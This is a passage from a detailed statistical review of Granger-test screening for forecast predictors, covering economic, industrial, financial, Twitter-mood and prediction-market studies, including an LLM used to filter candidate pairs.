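They had more success with averaging. They made a separate forecast from each candidate, dropped the highest and lowest, and took the mean of the rest. For consumer price inflation, this average beat the AR benchmark in 41 of 42 combinations of country, horizon and period, and tied in the other. For the GDP deflator, a broader price measure, it won in 35 of 39 cases, and at worst its mean squared forecast error was 4% higher than the benchmark's.

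The results for growth show what averaging gives up and what it protects against. These are relative MSFEs for US GDP growth four quarters ahead:

| Forecast | 1971–84 | 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Term spread alone | 0.48 | 2.51 |
| Average of forecasts from asset prices | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Average of forecasts from all predictors | 0.82 | 1.01 |

A forecaster who used the average would have missed half of the term spread's early gain but avoided nearly all of the later loss. But the average was no better than the benchmark in the second period, so it protected against bad predictors but did not replace the good one that had stopped working.

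Averaging works because different relations tend to break at different times and in different directions. If n forecasts each have an extra error with variance v, and any two of these errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average extra error is

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging 20 forecasts removes 95% of the extra variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but less than half if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. This is consistent with another of Stock and Watson's results: averaging helped less when they added the term spread to every growth model and a measure of industrial activity to every inflation model. The growth forecasts, for example, then all shared the errors caused by the term spread's failure, and averaging could not cancel them.

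These averages included both predictors that had passed the Granger test and predictors that had failed it. Stock and Watson grouped the forecasts by type of predictor, not by test result, so their averages show that forecasters can do well without screening, but not whether screening first would have helped or hurt.

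## Forecast comparisons with and without screening

Other researchers have measured the effect of screening by forecasting the same target from screened and unscreened predictors and comparing the errors. Screening helped most when the forecasting model would otherwise have overfitted a long list of predictors. The gains were often small or negative when the model already shrank its coefficients or summarised its predictors.

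### Screening before extracting factors

Factors, the weighted averages that summarise a large set of series, are usually the same for every target. In *Forecasting economic time series using targeted predictors*, Bai and Ng (2008) asked whether forecasts improve when the factors are computed only from series that help to predict the target.

Bai and Ng's 2006 working paper gives the procedure and results in full. The main target was US consumer price inflation over the next 1, 6, 12 or 24 months, measured as the difference from the latest month's rate. The candidates were 132 monthly series from 1960 to 2003. For each candidate x and horizon h, they estimated

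$$y_{t+h} = a + b_1 z_t + b_2 z_{t-1} + b_3 z_{t-2} + b_4 z_{t-3} + c\,x_t + e_{t+h}$$

where y is the target and z is the monthly change in inflation. They kept the candidate if the t-statistic of c exceeded a cutoff in absolute value. At one month ahead, y and z are the same series, so this is a Granger test with four lags of the target and one lag of the candidate. At longer horizons, it tests whether the candidate predicts the target directly at that horizon, given the same four lags.

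Bai and Ng call this rule hard thresholding and try cutoffs of 1.28, 1.65 and 2.58. They describe these as the 10%, 5% and 1% levels of a two-sided test, but 1.28 and 1.65 correspond to 20% and 10%.

They computed factors from the series that passed and let the BIC choose which factors to use. The forecasts started in March 1970, with ten years of earlier data. Each month they repeated the whole procedure, including the screen, which gave about 400 forecasts for each horizon. The table shows the relative MSFE against an AR benchmark with four lags:

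| Months ahead | Factors from all 132 series | Cutoff of 1.28 | Cutoff of 1.65 | Top 30 series by LARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 24 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

One month ahead, the 1.65 cutoff lowered the squared error by about 5% compared with using every series. At 12 and 24 months, it raised the squared error by 8% and 9%. The strictest cutoff also did worse than no screening at the three longer horizons.

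According to the abstract of the published article, using fewer but informative predictors improved forecasts at all horizons. At 12 and 24 months, the improvements came from a different method, least angle regression (LARS). Bai and Ng point out that one-at-a-time tests can select series that are too similar. LARS tends to avoid near-duplicates because it adds predictors step by step, based on their correlation with what the chosen ones have not yet explained. The LARS column shows the best of three penalty settings, so it slightly overstates how well LARS forecasts.

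Bai and Ng also put LARS-selected series into the regression without extracting factors. At 12 months, the top five series gave a relative MSFE of about 0.60, the same as factors from all 132 series. When they chose the number of series by BIC, about 13 on average, the relative MSFE rose to 0.72 to 0.75. At 24 months, the top five did much worse than the factors, with a relative MSFE of 0.65 to 0.70.

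In 12-month forecasts, the 1.65 cutoff raised the squared error by 17% in the 1980s and lowered it by 12% in the 1990s. When the target was instead personal income, retail sales, industrial production or employment, the cutoff lowered the 12-month squared error by 0.4% to 4.5% over the full period. Bai and Ng did not test whether any of these differences were statistically significant.

The set of series that passed changed considerably over time. For one-month forecasts with the 1.65 cutoff, an average of 32 series passed in the 1970s, 62 in the 1980s and 74 in the 1990s. Part of this growth probably occurred because weak relations became easier to detect as the data record grew longer. Only 13 of the 132 series passed in more than 80% of the months. Interest rates passed most often for one-month forecasts, and the real money supply and housing starts passed most often for twelve-month forecasts.

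At the 12-month horizon, 54 series passed the screen in more than 80% of the months. Bai and Ng conclude that more variables have predictive power at long horizons. However, they do not mention correcting for the correlated errors of overlapping forecasts, which can inflate the t-statistics.

### More series than months of data

In *The predictive power of the business and bank sentiment of firms*, Wilms, Gelper and Croux had 150 candidate series but only 40 months of data. This is a harder problem than one with 132 series and several hundred months of data, which a factor model can handle. The candidate series came from surveys of German firms in ten industries. For each industry, nine series measured how firms saw their own business and six measured how they saw the banks. The targets were eight measures of German industrial production and trade.

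The screen kept or dropped whole blocks of series, such as the nine business series for construction. There were 20 blocks, and the test for each one worked as follows:

1. Regress the target on its own lags and the lags of all 150 series, using the adaptive Lasso. Compute a test statistic from the coefficients of the block.
2. Fit the model again without the block. Use it to generate 500 artificial versions of the target by resampling the errors, so that the block has no effect in any of them.
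3. Compute the same statistic for each artificial version. The p-value is the share of these statistics that exceed the real one, with ties counting as half.
4. Keep the block if the p-value is below 1%.

This is a joint Granger test for data with fewer observations than coefficients, which make an ordinary joint test impossible. In simulations of the same size, it had a false positive rate of 5.1% at the 5% level.

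Wilms and colleagues then made one-month-ahead forecasts from rolling windows of 30 months, using three models with and without the screen. The table shows how screening changed the mean absolute forecast error:

| Forecasting model | Targets with a lower error after screening | Average change over all eight targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Lasso | 7 of 8 | −29% |
| Factor model | 8 of 8 | −15% |
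| Bayesian shrinkage | 5 of 8 | −2% |

Wilms and colleagues report larger average gains of 40%, 20% and 10%. The 10% gain for Bayesian shrinkage matches the average for only the five targets whose forecasts improved.

Bayesian shrinkage pulls every coefficient towards zero but drops none, so it already limits how much useless predictors can worsen a forecast. For wholesale trade, screening cut the adaptive Lasso's error from 1.52 to 0.57, but Bayesian shrinkage on all 150 series had an error of 0.53. This unscreened model had the lowest error for three of the eight targets, and screened models had the lowest for the other five. In the simulations, screening lowered the factor model's error by 38% and the adaptive Lasso's by 13%, but raised the Bayesian model's by 20%.

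The German comparison rests on only ten forecasts for each target, so a single unusual month could change the ranking. It also has no AR benchmark, so a model using only the target's own past might have done better than any of those tested.

### Near-duplicates among the series that pass

*A Causality Based Feature Selection Approach for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Hmamouche, Casali and Lakhal, 2017) presents a method meant to avoid selecting several series with the same information. If two candidates both Granger-cause the target, but one also Granger-causes the other, using both may add little over using one. The method tests every pair of candidates for Granger causality in both directions and measures how closely the two are linked as one minus the smaller p-value. It then uses this measure to group the candidates into k clusters and keeps the candidate from each cluster with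 the smallest p-value for Granger-causing the target.

A p-value is a crude measure of closeness, because in a long record weakly and strongly linked pairs can both have p-values near zero.

Hmamouche and colleagues tested the method on six targets. The French CAC 40 share index had eight candidates and 1,090 observations, the Istanbul share index had seven and 563, and four measures of US economic activity came from a set of 36 monthly series with 360 observations. They forecast one step ahead over the last tenth of each record, using a vector error correction model. The benchmark was an ARIMA model, which uses only the target's own past values and past errors. Squaring the error ratios in the paper gives these relative MSFEs:

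| Target | Plain Granger screen | Clustering, best k | Clustering, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC 40 index | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Istanbul index | 1.52 | 0.96 | 1.26 |
| US industrial production | 2.93 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| US personal income | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| US hours worked | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| US manufacturing and trade sales | 1.39 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The plain screen, which selects candidates by their Granger-causal link to the target without clustering, did worse than the benchmark on four of the six targets. For industrial production, it almost tripled the squared error. For the Istanbul index, the model with all seven candidates already forecast poorly, with a relative MSFE of 1.45, and screening made the forecast slightly worse.

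Clustering beat the benchmark on every target when Hmamouche and colleagues chose the k that gave the best results in the test period. A forecaster would have to fix k in advance. With k set to 4 throughout, clustering beat the benchmark on four targets and lost on two. The choice of k can greatly affect accuracy. With 11 predictors, for example, the squared error for industrial production was six times the benchmark's.

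*GFSM* (Hmamouche, Przymus and colleagues, 2017), a longer article on the method, used US and Australian economic data and several forecasting models. It reports that the method gave more accurate forecasts than principal components, factor analysis and the other selection methods tested.

### Industrial sensors

Factories often need to know a quantity that is slow or expensive to measure, so engineers build models that estimate it from cheap sensors such as thermometers and flow meters. *Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling* (Chen, Li and Zio, 2026) compared ways of choosing the sensor readings for these models in two cases. The first case was estimating the butane content at the bottom of a refinery column from seven sensors, with 1,596 observations for building the model and 598 for testing it. The second was estimating the concentration of a chemical in a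 stirred tank from nine sensors, with 1,600 observations for building and 800 for testing. The model could use up to 100 lags of each sensor, giving 700 possible inputs in the first case and 900 in the second.

The forecasting model was partial least squares, a linear method that compresses its inputs into a few components. For the Granger method, Chen and colleagues measured the strength of each sensor's link at different delays and chose the cutoff that gave the lowest error on a validation set. The table shows the root mean squared error in the test period:

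| Selection method | Refinery column | Stirred tank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.122 | 0.141 |
| Granger | 0.119 | 0.126 |
| Correlation | 0.106 | 0.095 |
| Random forest importance | 0.114 | 0.129 |
| Transfer entropy | 0.114 | 0.158 |
| Convergent cross mapping | 0.099 | 0.077 |

Transfer entropy is a nonlinear relative of Granger causality. Convergent cross mapping checks whether the analyst can reconstruct a sensor's past values from the target's history, on the reasoning that a variable that affects the target leaves traces in that history.

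Granger selection improved on no selection in both cases but did worse than plain correlation. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the strong dependence among the sensors and the test's restriction to linear effects. Another explanation is that these models cannot include the target's own lags, because nobody measures the target while the plant is running. A sensor that repeats information from the target's past is therefore valuable here. Correlation will find such a sensor, but a Granger test counts only the information a sensor adds to the target's own past.

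The result also depended on the model. When Chen and colleagues replaced partial least squares with support vector regression, a nonlinear method, Granger selection raised the error for the refinery column from 0.121 without selection to 0.164. Correlation raised it to 0.152, while cross mapping lowered it to 0.114. They used the nonlinear model's default settings, so tuning could change these figures. The main results are averages over many splits of the earlier data into training and validation sets, but each case has only one test period.

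### Stock returns

Oliveira, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Inspired Models for Financial Time Series Forecasting*, forecast monthly returns on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, using data from 2000 to 2022 on 136 predictors, mostly US economic series. Each month they reselected the predictors using all the data so far, then fitted an ordinary linear regression on the selected predictors. One selection method was a joint Granger test. Two others, Dynotears and VAR-LiNGAM, are designed to estimate a network of causal links. The comparison method, sequential selection, adds or removes one predictor at a time according to the squared error.

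The root mean squared errors, in percentage points of monthly return, were:

| Selection method | Normal periods | Crises |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Granger test | 4.84 | 6.93 |
| Dynotears | 4.62 | 6.64 |
| VAR-LiNGAM, after clustering the candidates | 4.41 | 6.29 |
| Sequential selection | 11.97 | 13.61 |

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that selecting causes as predictors makes forecasts more stable, especially in crises. But sequential selection did so badly that beating it is weak evidence, and the study doesn't include forecasts based on the historical average, all the predictors or a shrinkage method.

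If the fund's reported figures for average return and return per unit of risk are annual, they imply that monthly returns had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points in normal periods and 6.4 in crises. Forecasting the average return every month would have given errors of about that size. Compared with that forecast, the squared errors after Granger screening were roughly a quarter larger in normal periods and a sixth larger in crises, so by this rough measure the selected predictors probably made the forecasts worse.

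The same forecasts looked much better as trading signals. Buying the fund when the forecast was positive and betting against it when the forecast was negative earned an average of 23.4% in crises, while the fund lost 5.6%. A forecast can have large errors and still get the direction right in the months when the fund's price moves most. With so few crises in the data, a few of those months could account for much of the gain.

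### Selecting predictors by forecast error

Instead of testing coefficients, a forecaster can try different sets of predictors and keep the set that forecasts best on held-out data. Braun, Fischbach and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Local States*, treat this as a practical form of Granger's definition, since a series belongs in the model only if it improves the prediction. Their method selects predictors for each series in three steps:

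1. Rank the other series by a pairwise measure such as transfer entropy.
2. Train a forecasting model on the top candidate, then the top two, and so on up to a limit. Accept a larger set only if it lowers the error on held-out data by more than a chosen percentage.
3. Remove the least useful predictor from the chosen set, and continue until a removal would raise the error by more than a second chosen percentage.

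The ranking keeps the search short. With 40 series, each target has more than 500 billion possible sets of predictors, and the second step tries at most 39 of them. But a predictor that is useful only in combination with others may rank too low for the method to try it.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on simulated physical systems whose true links they knew. One system had 90 variables in 30 separate groups of three. The selected predictors gave accurate forecasts for about 1,000 steps, while a single model using all 90 variables could not forecast the system at all. The comparison overstates the benefit of selection because the single model had only linear terms. Nonlinear terms for 90 variables needed more memory than was available.

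The second system had 40 variables, each with three true drivers. The method found all the drivers but kept about eight variables on average. The extra ones were mostly close neighbours of the target, which carry some of the same information as the drivers. Forecasts stayed accurate for 5.3 Lyapunov times (a unit based on how quickly small errors grow in a chaotic system) with the selected predictors and 5.2 with the true drivers, a difference well within the variation between runs. These extra predictors therefore did no visible harm, as in the OCMT simulations.

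Leaving out real predictors hurt forecasts more. In a simulation based on the British power grid, one version of the forecasting model stayed accurate for a median of 601 steps with the true links, but for 140 with the predictors it selected, which left out 18% of the true links. A version designed around the grid's equations found 96% of the links and forecast about as well as it did with the true network. Selecting predictors by forecast error therefore depends on having a suitable forecasting model from the start.

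Braun and colleagues have not yet applied the method to real data, and their records are far longer and cleaner than most economic ones. With 100 quarters of noisy data, the held-out errors would often be too imprecise to rank the sets reliably, and trying many sets would favour those that did well by chance.

### Screening on data from the test period

An example shows why it matters to follow Stock and Watson's rule that selection must use only earlier data. Suppose a target and 500 candidates are all random noise, recorded for 100 quarters. A forecaster picks the candidate whose past is most correlated with the target, estimates its coefficient on the first 80 quarters, and forecasts the last 20.

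If the forecaster picks the candidate using only the first 80 quarters, its MSFE relative to a forecast of the target's mean averages about 1.13. The candidate has no predictive value, and its coefficient is large only because it had the best chance fit of the 500. If the forecaster picks it using all 100 quarters, the relative MSFE averages about 0.92, because the candidate is now chosen partly for a chance match in the last 20 quarters, which are also used to evaluate the forecasts. The apparent gain of 8% would disappear in new data.

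If a predictor is chosen using data from the test period, information from that period leaks into the forecasts even when the coefficient is estimated only on earlier data. Choosing the number of predictors, the lag length or the cutoff this way causes the same problem. To avoid it, the forecaster has to rerun the whole selection at each forecast date with the data available then, or make the selection once before the test period begins. Selecting only once may understate what a forecaster who keeps updating the screen could achieve.

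The studies differ in how well they meet this condition, and in whether they include an unscreened forecast:

| Application | When selection took place | Unscreened comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US inflation | Every month, on earlier data | Factors from all series |
| German sentiment surveys | Apparently in each rolling window | All three models, on all series |
| Share indices and US activity | Not stated; test errors decided the number of predictors | Only for the two share indices |
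| Industrial sensors | Once, before the test period | Model with all sensors |
| S&P 500 returns | Every month, on earlier data | None |
| Simulated physical systems | Once, before the final test | Simpler model with all variables |

Among the studies of real data, only Wilms and colleagues compared screening with a shrinkage regression on all the candidate predictors. Forecasters need this comparison most, because shrinkage is the main alternative to dropping predictors.

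Ignoring publication delays can also leak future information into a forecast. January figures often come out in February, so a forecast made at the end of January cannot use them. Oliveira and colleagues allowed for this by moving the economic series forward by one month.

### Whether other series help at all

Screening can improve a forecast only if some of the candidates are useful. *MixBench-TS* examines how often this is true for modern neural networks. It compares two versions of a network called TSMixer, one that combines information from all the series in a dataset and one that forecasts each series only from its own past. On ten commonly used forecasting datasets, including electricity use, road traffic and exchange rates, the second version was more accurate on every one. Using the other series raised the squared error by a median of 4.9%.

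On the benchmark's six simulated chaotic systems, where the series drive each other, using the other series as predictors lowered the squared error by a median of 4.6%. On its ten real datasets, from fields such as hydrology, energy and health, the median reduction was 1.7%. The researchers picked the real datasets because the other series improved the forecasts, so these results do not show how common such cases are.

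The comparison is only between models that use all of the other series and models that use none. In the standard datasets, useless series might have cancelled the benefit of a few good ones, in which case a screen could have helped. The results still show that extra series do not necessarily improve a forecast, so a forecaster should always include a model based on the target's own past.

*MixBench-TS* also tested the Granger measure on six artificial datasets with known links. The measure gave the right answer for the dataset with no link, the one with a linear link in the same period and the one with a lagged linear link. It failed on the other three, which involved squared values or the product of two series. Lagged mutual information, which detects any kind of dependence, was right on all six. But it ignores the target's own past, so as a screen it would also pass a series that only repeats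 old values of the target.

### Pretrained forecasting models

Some of the newest forecasting models are pretrained on large collections of time series and can forecast a new series without further training. At first, most of them used only the target's own past. *Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting with Covariates via In-Context Learning* (2025) says that existing pretrained models struggled to use other series, called covariates. According to *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026), still only a few models could use covariates without retraining, including Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) says that the most recent models infer a covariate's effect from the past examples in the input and apply it to the forecast.

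The main reason to screen out weak predictors is that estimating their coefficients adds noise. That reason does not apply to a pretrained model, which does not fit new coefficients and may have learned in training to ignore irrelevant series. But the model still infers each covariate's relevance from a limited record, so a chance match with the target series could distort its forecasts too.

A Granger test is also a poor guide for covariates whose future values the forecaster already knows, such as planned prices or public holidays. Suppose a shop runs promotions in randomly chosen weeks and each one raises sales only in that week. Past promotions don't help predict next week's sales, so the promotion series fails the Granger test. But the shop knows whether it will run a promotion next week, and including that in the model would improve the forecast.

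Because these models are already trained, a forecaster can check a covariate by making past forecasts with and without it and comparing the errors. As with any search, the final comparison needs later data that played no part in choosing the covariates. That data should also postdate the model's training, since the training data may include the historical series.

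## Case studies from social media and prediction markets

In 2010 a Granger screen seemed to show that the mood of Twitter users predicts the stock market, and a hedge fund set out to trade on the result. In 2026 another group used Granger tests to find links between contracts on a prediction market, then asked a language model which links made economic sense. Both groups ran large searches but checked the results on little later data, with 15 trading days in the first case and about 70 trades per portfolio in the second.

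### Seven measures of mood on Twitter

Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010), in *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, collected 9.85 million tweets posted between 28 February and 19 December 2008. They kept only tweets in which people described themselves or their feelings, with phrases such as "I feel" or "I'm", and built seven daily mood series from them. One series compared the numbers of positive and negative tweets, using word lists from the OpinionFinder program. The other six measured how calm, alert, sure, vital, kind and happy people were, using a psychological questionnaire they had expanded from 72 terms to 964.

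The target was the daily change in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies. They ran a Granger test on each series with one to seven lags, using data up to 3 November, the day before the presidential election. The p-values were:

| Lags | Calm | Lowest of the other six series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.218 |
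| 5 | 0.036 | 0.173 |
| 6 | 0.065 | 0.081 |
| 7 | 0.157 | 0.150 |

Four of the 49 tests were significant at the 5% level, all of them for Calm. If none of the series had predictive content, about 2.5 tests would be significant by chance on average.

Counting series is more informative than counting tests, because tests at neighbouring lag lengths overlap. If each useless series has a 12% chance of passing when tested at five lag lengths, as calculated earlier, the chance that at least one of seven independent useless series passes is about 59%. The mood series overlap, which lowers this figure, but Bollen and colleagues tried seven lag lengths, which raises it. A Bonferroni correction for the seven series alone would require a p-value below 0.007, and the lowest for Calm is 0.013.

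It is also unclear which days the tests covered. The stated period has 174 trading days, but a footnote gives the length of the index series as 64 days, the number of trading days from 1 August to 30 October. For that shorter period, Bollen and colleagues report an even lower p-value for Calm with three lags, 0.009.

### A forecasting test of 15 days

The forecasting model was a self-organizing fuzzy neural network, which adds its own nodes as it learns. Bollen and colleagues trained it on data up to 28 November and forecast the index on the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December. Every version used the index's last three values, and most also used the last three values of one or two mood series:

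| Mood series added | Days with the right direction (of 15) | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1.94% |
| OpinionFinder | 11 | 1.95% |
| Calm | 13 | 1.83% |
| Calm and Alert | 9 | 2.03% |
| Calm and Sure | 7 | 2.13% |
| Calm and Vital | 9 | 2.05% |
| Calm and Kind | 11 | 1.85% |
| Calm and Happy | 12 | 1.79% |

The 2010 abstract gave the best accuracy as 87.6%, but 13 out of 15 is 86.7%. Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2011) corrected the figure in the journal version.

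"Twitter mood predicts the stock market" reports that random guessing would get exactly 13 of 15 days right 0.32% of the time. That figure does not measure the value of the mood data, because the network without any mood series already got 11 days right. If that network's true accuracy was 73%, a model with the same accuracy would get at least 13 days right about 19% of the time. The paper tested seven versions with mood data, which gave it several chances to find such a result.

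The Granger screen used only data from before the test period, as Stock and Watson's rule requires. However, the researchers chose the test period partly because the market had settled after the autumn's turmoil, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform in other conditions.

### What failed to replicate

Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, bought tweets from Twitter that matched the same phrases as the original study. They had about 90% of the original data, since some tweets had been deleted. The original method of scoring words was proprietary, so they built their own measures of calm. As their main measure, they chose one that counted calm and anxious words because it looked most like the published Calm series.

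They then ran Granger tests on the original period and on a longer one that began on 19 July 2007. The p-values for the main measure were:

| Lags | From February 2008 | From July 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.126 |

Each figure is the lowest from several ways of handling weekend tweets, which biases the table towards finding an effect. A weak effect appears in the original period, significant at five lags but not at two, and disappears in the longer period.

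Lachanski and Pav suspect that the original start date was chosen to give low p-values, because the study gave no reason for leaving out earlier tweets. A steady relation should have been easier to detect with 328 trading days than with 174. But Twitter had few users in 2007, so the mood data for that year are noisier, which could have hidden a real relation.

They also forecast the last 40 trading days of 2008 with and without their mood measure, using a linear model and a flexible nonlinear one. The relative MSFE here compares each model with the same model without mood:

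| Model | Training data from | Relative MSFE | Days right without mood | Days right with mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | July 2007 | 0.99 | 24 | 25 |
| Nonlinear | July 2007 | 0.80 | 27 | 23 |
| Linear | February 2008 | 0.94 | 24 | 24 |
| Nonlinear | February 2008 | 0.58 | 20 | 22 |

Lachanski and Pav's test is inconclusive about whether mood predicts the market. They conclude that it did not, and none of the changes in direction accuracy was statistically significant, but adding mood lowered the squared error in all four comparisons. The large reductions came from the nonlinear model, which forecast so badly that even with mood it did worse than the linear model without it. The linear model's reductions in error, 1% and 6%, are too small to distinguish from chance with 40 forecasts. The test gives no support to an accuracy anywhere near 87%.

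### Information from the future

The original mood series may also have contained information from later days. Bollen and colleagues standardized each series by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated over the k days before and after each date. Suppose people feel calmer on days when the market rises. A rise tomorrow then increases tomorrow's calm, which increases the average subtracted from today's score. This lowers today's adjusted score, so low calm seems to predict a rise.

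Lachanski and Pav derive the approximate size of this effect. If the day's market change accounts for a share R² of the variance in mood, the false correlation with each of the next k days is

$$\rho \approx -\frac{R}{2k+1}$$

With R² = 0.5 and k = 4, it is about −0.08, although mood predicts nothing.

The journal version says that the neural network used unadjusted series, but does not say whether the Granger tests did. This flaw probably does not explain the result, because Lachanski and Pav's own series did not pass the Granger test when they adjusted it in the same way. The false correlation in the example is also negative, whereas the original study describes rises in calm followed by rises in the market.

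### Replies and the hedge fund

Lachanski and Pav say that they contacted the original researchers repeatedly from 2012 and received no meaningful response. The closest thing to a reply involved an earlier critic's letter to the journal. According to mathbabe's blog post *Academic publishing versus retraction* (2015), two reviewers saw merit in the letter, but the editor rejected it after a further, scathing review that carried the name of one of the original authors.

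Anonymous readers argued about the statistics in the comments below the post. One defended the study, saying random p-values would almost never produce a run of low values like Calm's. This argument assumes the tests are independent, but they overlap.

Suppose Calm matched the market at a lag of two days by chance, giving a p-value of 0.013 with two lags. If each further lag improved the fit only as much as a useless lag does on average, the p-values for three, four and five lags would be about 0.021, 0.030 and 0.039. The reported values are 0.022, 0.030 and 0.036, so the four significant results are little stronger evidence than one. Lachanski and Pav reject this explanation because daily changes in the index are autocorrelated, but the regressions include the index's own lags, which should largely account for that.

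Derwent Capital Markets, the hedge fund that hired two of the researchers as consultants, closed less than a year after it opened. Pav had calculated that a sustained accuracy of 86.7% would give a Sharpe ratio (the return above the safe rate, divided by its volatility) of more than 8, far above that of any published market-timing strategy. The closure suggests the fund never had such accuracy. It is weak evidence against a smaller effect, because funds fail for many reasons and other traders could have exploited the pattern once it was public.

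### Links between prediction-market contracts

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Risk Manager*, added a second filter to the Granger screen. Their data came from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as whether inflation will exceed 3%. A contract's price gives the market's estimate of the event's probability. The study used 554 economics markets from October 2021 to November 2025 and repeated these steps for 18 test periods:

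1. Run Granger tests on pairs of markets over 60 days, in both directions and with one to five lags. Keep the strongest result for each pair.
2. Keep the 100 pairs with the lowest p-values.
3. Form one portfolio from the 20 pairs with the lowest p-values. Form another by having GPT-5-nano, a small language model from OpenAI, re-rank the 100 pairs by plausibility, and take the top 20.
4. Over the next 30 days, trade the second contract in a pair on the day after the price of the first one moves. Close the trade after seven days.

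The language model received the titles of the two events but no prices. It was instructed in the prompt to be sceptical and to judge whether a real economic mechanism connected the events, how strong that mechanism was, and whether the two should move in the same or opposite directions.

The 554 markets form 306,362 possible directed pairs. If all were useless, about 15,300 would still pass a single test at the 5% level, and more would pass if each pair were tested at five lag lengths and the best result kept. The real number of tests was smaller because the markets were not all open at the same time, but even 75 open markets would give 5,550 directed pairs and about 280 chance passes at one lag length. Useless pairs could therefore fill the list of 100, leaving many for a second filter to remove.

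### About 70 trades per portfolio

The main results were:

| | 20 lowest p-values | Re-ranked by language model |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Average gain on winning trades | $724 | $636 |
| Average loss on losing trades | $649 | $347 |
| Total profit | $4,100 | $12,500 |

The paper gives no trade counts, but the averages imply them. The first column is consistent with 37 wins in 72 trades, and the second with 36 wins in 66. Both trade totals are surprisingly low for 360 selected pairs in each portfolio and a rule that trades on any price movement. Each win rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the 3-point difference is no evidence that the language model chose more winners.

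Most of the extra profit came from smaller losses. The re-ranked portfolio lost about $10,400 on 30 trades, while the other lost $22,700 on 35. A few trades could account for this difference. The reported profits suggest that each trade gained or lost $100 per percentage point. If so, one contract falling from 90% to 6% would cost $8,400, the same amount as the difference in total profit between the two portfolios.

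Kim and colleagues also tried six other holding periods, from one to 21 days. The re-ranked portfolio had a higher win rate and a smaller average loss for all of them. The gap in win rates was smallest at seven days, the period used for the main result, so they did not choose that period to make their method look better. But all seven versions use the same pairs and overlapping price movements, so they are far from seven independent confirmations.

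A further problem is that the language model may already have known how many of the events turned out. Its training data ended in May 2024, so Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison using only trades entered after that month. Win rates were 61.8% for the p-value portfolio and 62.1% for the re-ranked one, with profits of $3,800 and $7,200. Subtracting the implied trades from the full results separates the two periods:

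| Trades entered | By p-value: wins | By p-value: profit | Re-ranked: wins | Re-ranked: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to May 2024 | 16 of 38 | $300 | 18 of 37 | $5,300 |
| After May 2024 | 21 of 34 | $3,800 | 18 of 29 | $7,200 |

Almost all of the win-rate advantage came from the period that the language model's training data could have covered. The average loss with the language model was still smaller after that period, at $418 compared with $700, but that comparison is based on 11 losing trades in one portfolio and 13 in the other.

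Trading profit is also an indirect measure of forecast accuracy. It depends on the size of a few price movements, and the calculation ignores fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. A more direct test would compare forecasts of the second contract's price with and without the first contract's past prices. As with the S&P 500 forecasts, a method can make money in a simulation while its forecast errors remain large.

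The study also has no comparison portfolio of 20 pairs drawn at random from the 100. The lowest p-values may come from thinly traded contracts with sudden price jumps. If so, almost any other way of choosing among the 100 would have reduced the losses.

### Subject knowledge as a second filter

Kim and colleagues list four profitable pairs that the language model had moved up the ranking. Judging by the contract titles, two of the proposed mechanisms run backwards in time. One pair uses a contract on a Japanese recession in 2026 to predict a contract on US growth in the first quarter of 2025. The other uses a contract on an Indian recession in 2026 to predict one on overdue property loans at the end of 2024.

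The language model's rationale for the Japanese pair was that recessions weaken demand and spread through trade and finance. This is true in general, but a recession in 2026 cannot slow growth in early 2025. The pair might still have predictive value if worries about the world economy affected the price of one contract before the other, in which case the language model accepted a useful predictor for the wrong reason.

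The Twitter study shows how easy it is to find a general mechanism. It cited research showing that emotions affect financial decisions, so a filter that required only a plausible mechanism would probably have kept Calm. Lachanski and Pav used more specific knowledge. Earlier research had found that changes in public mood affect the market at once and that the effect usually fades within a day, whereas Calm showed no effect after one day and then an effect that lasted several days. The reported accuracy was also higher than in any of the several dozen studies of text-based market prediction they compared it with.

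An expert who asks when an effect should appear, how long it should last and how large it could be will reject more coincidences than one who asks only whether a mechanism exists. But critics who already doubted the result raised these objections after it was famous, so the objections do not show that an expert would have rejected Calm in advance.

A second filter helps less if it rejects many useful predictors along with the useless ones. In the earlier example of 500 candidates, 12 useful and 24 useless series passed the 5% test. Suppose an expert then keeps 80% of the useful series and 30% of the useless ones, leaving about 10 useful and 7 useless. Tightening the p-value cutoff to 0.016 without an expert would leave 8.5 useful and 7.9 useless. Even a fairly good expert would improve only a little on a stricter test, though a forecaster could combine the two.

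Neither case study reports these two rates. A filter that requires a real cause, as the Kalshi prompt does, may also reject predictors that are useful but not causal, like the barometer. To measure any resulting loss of accuracy, researchers would have to keep forecasting with both the rejected and the accepted predictors.

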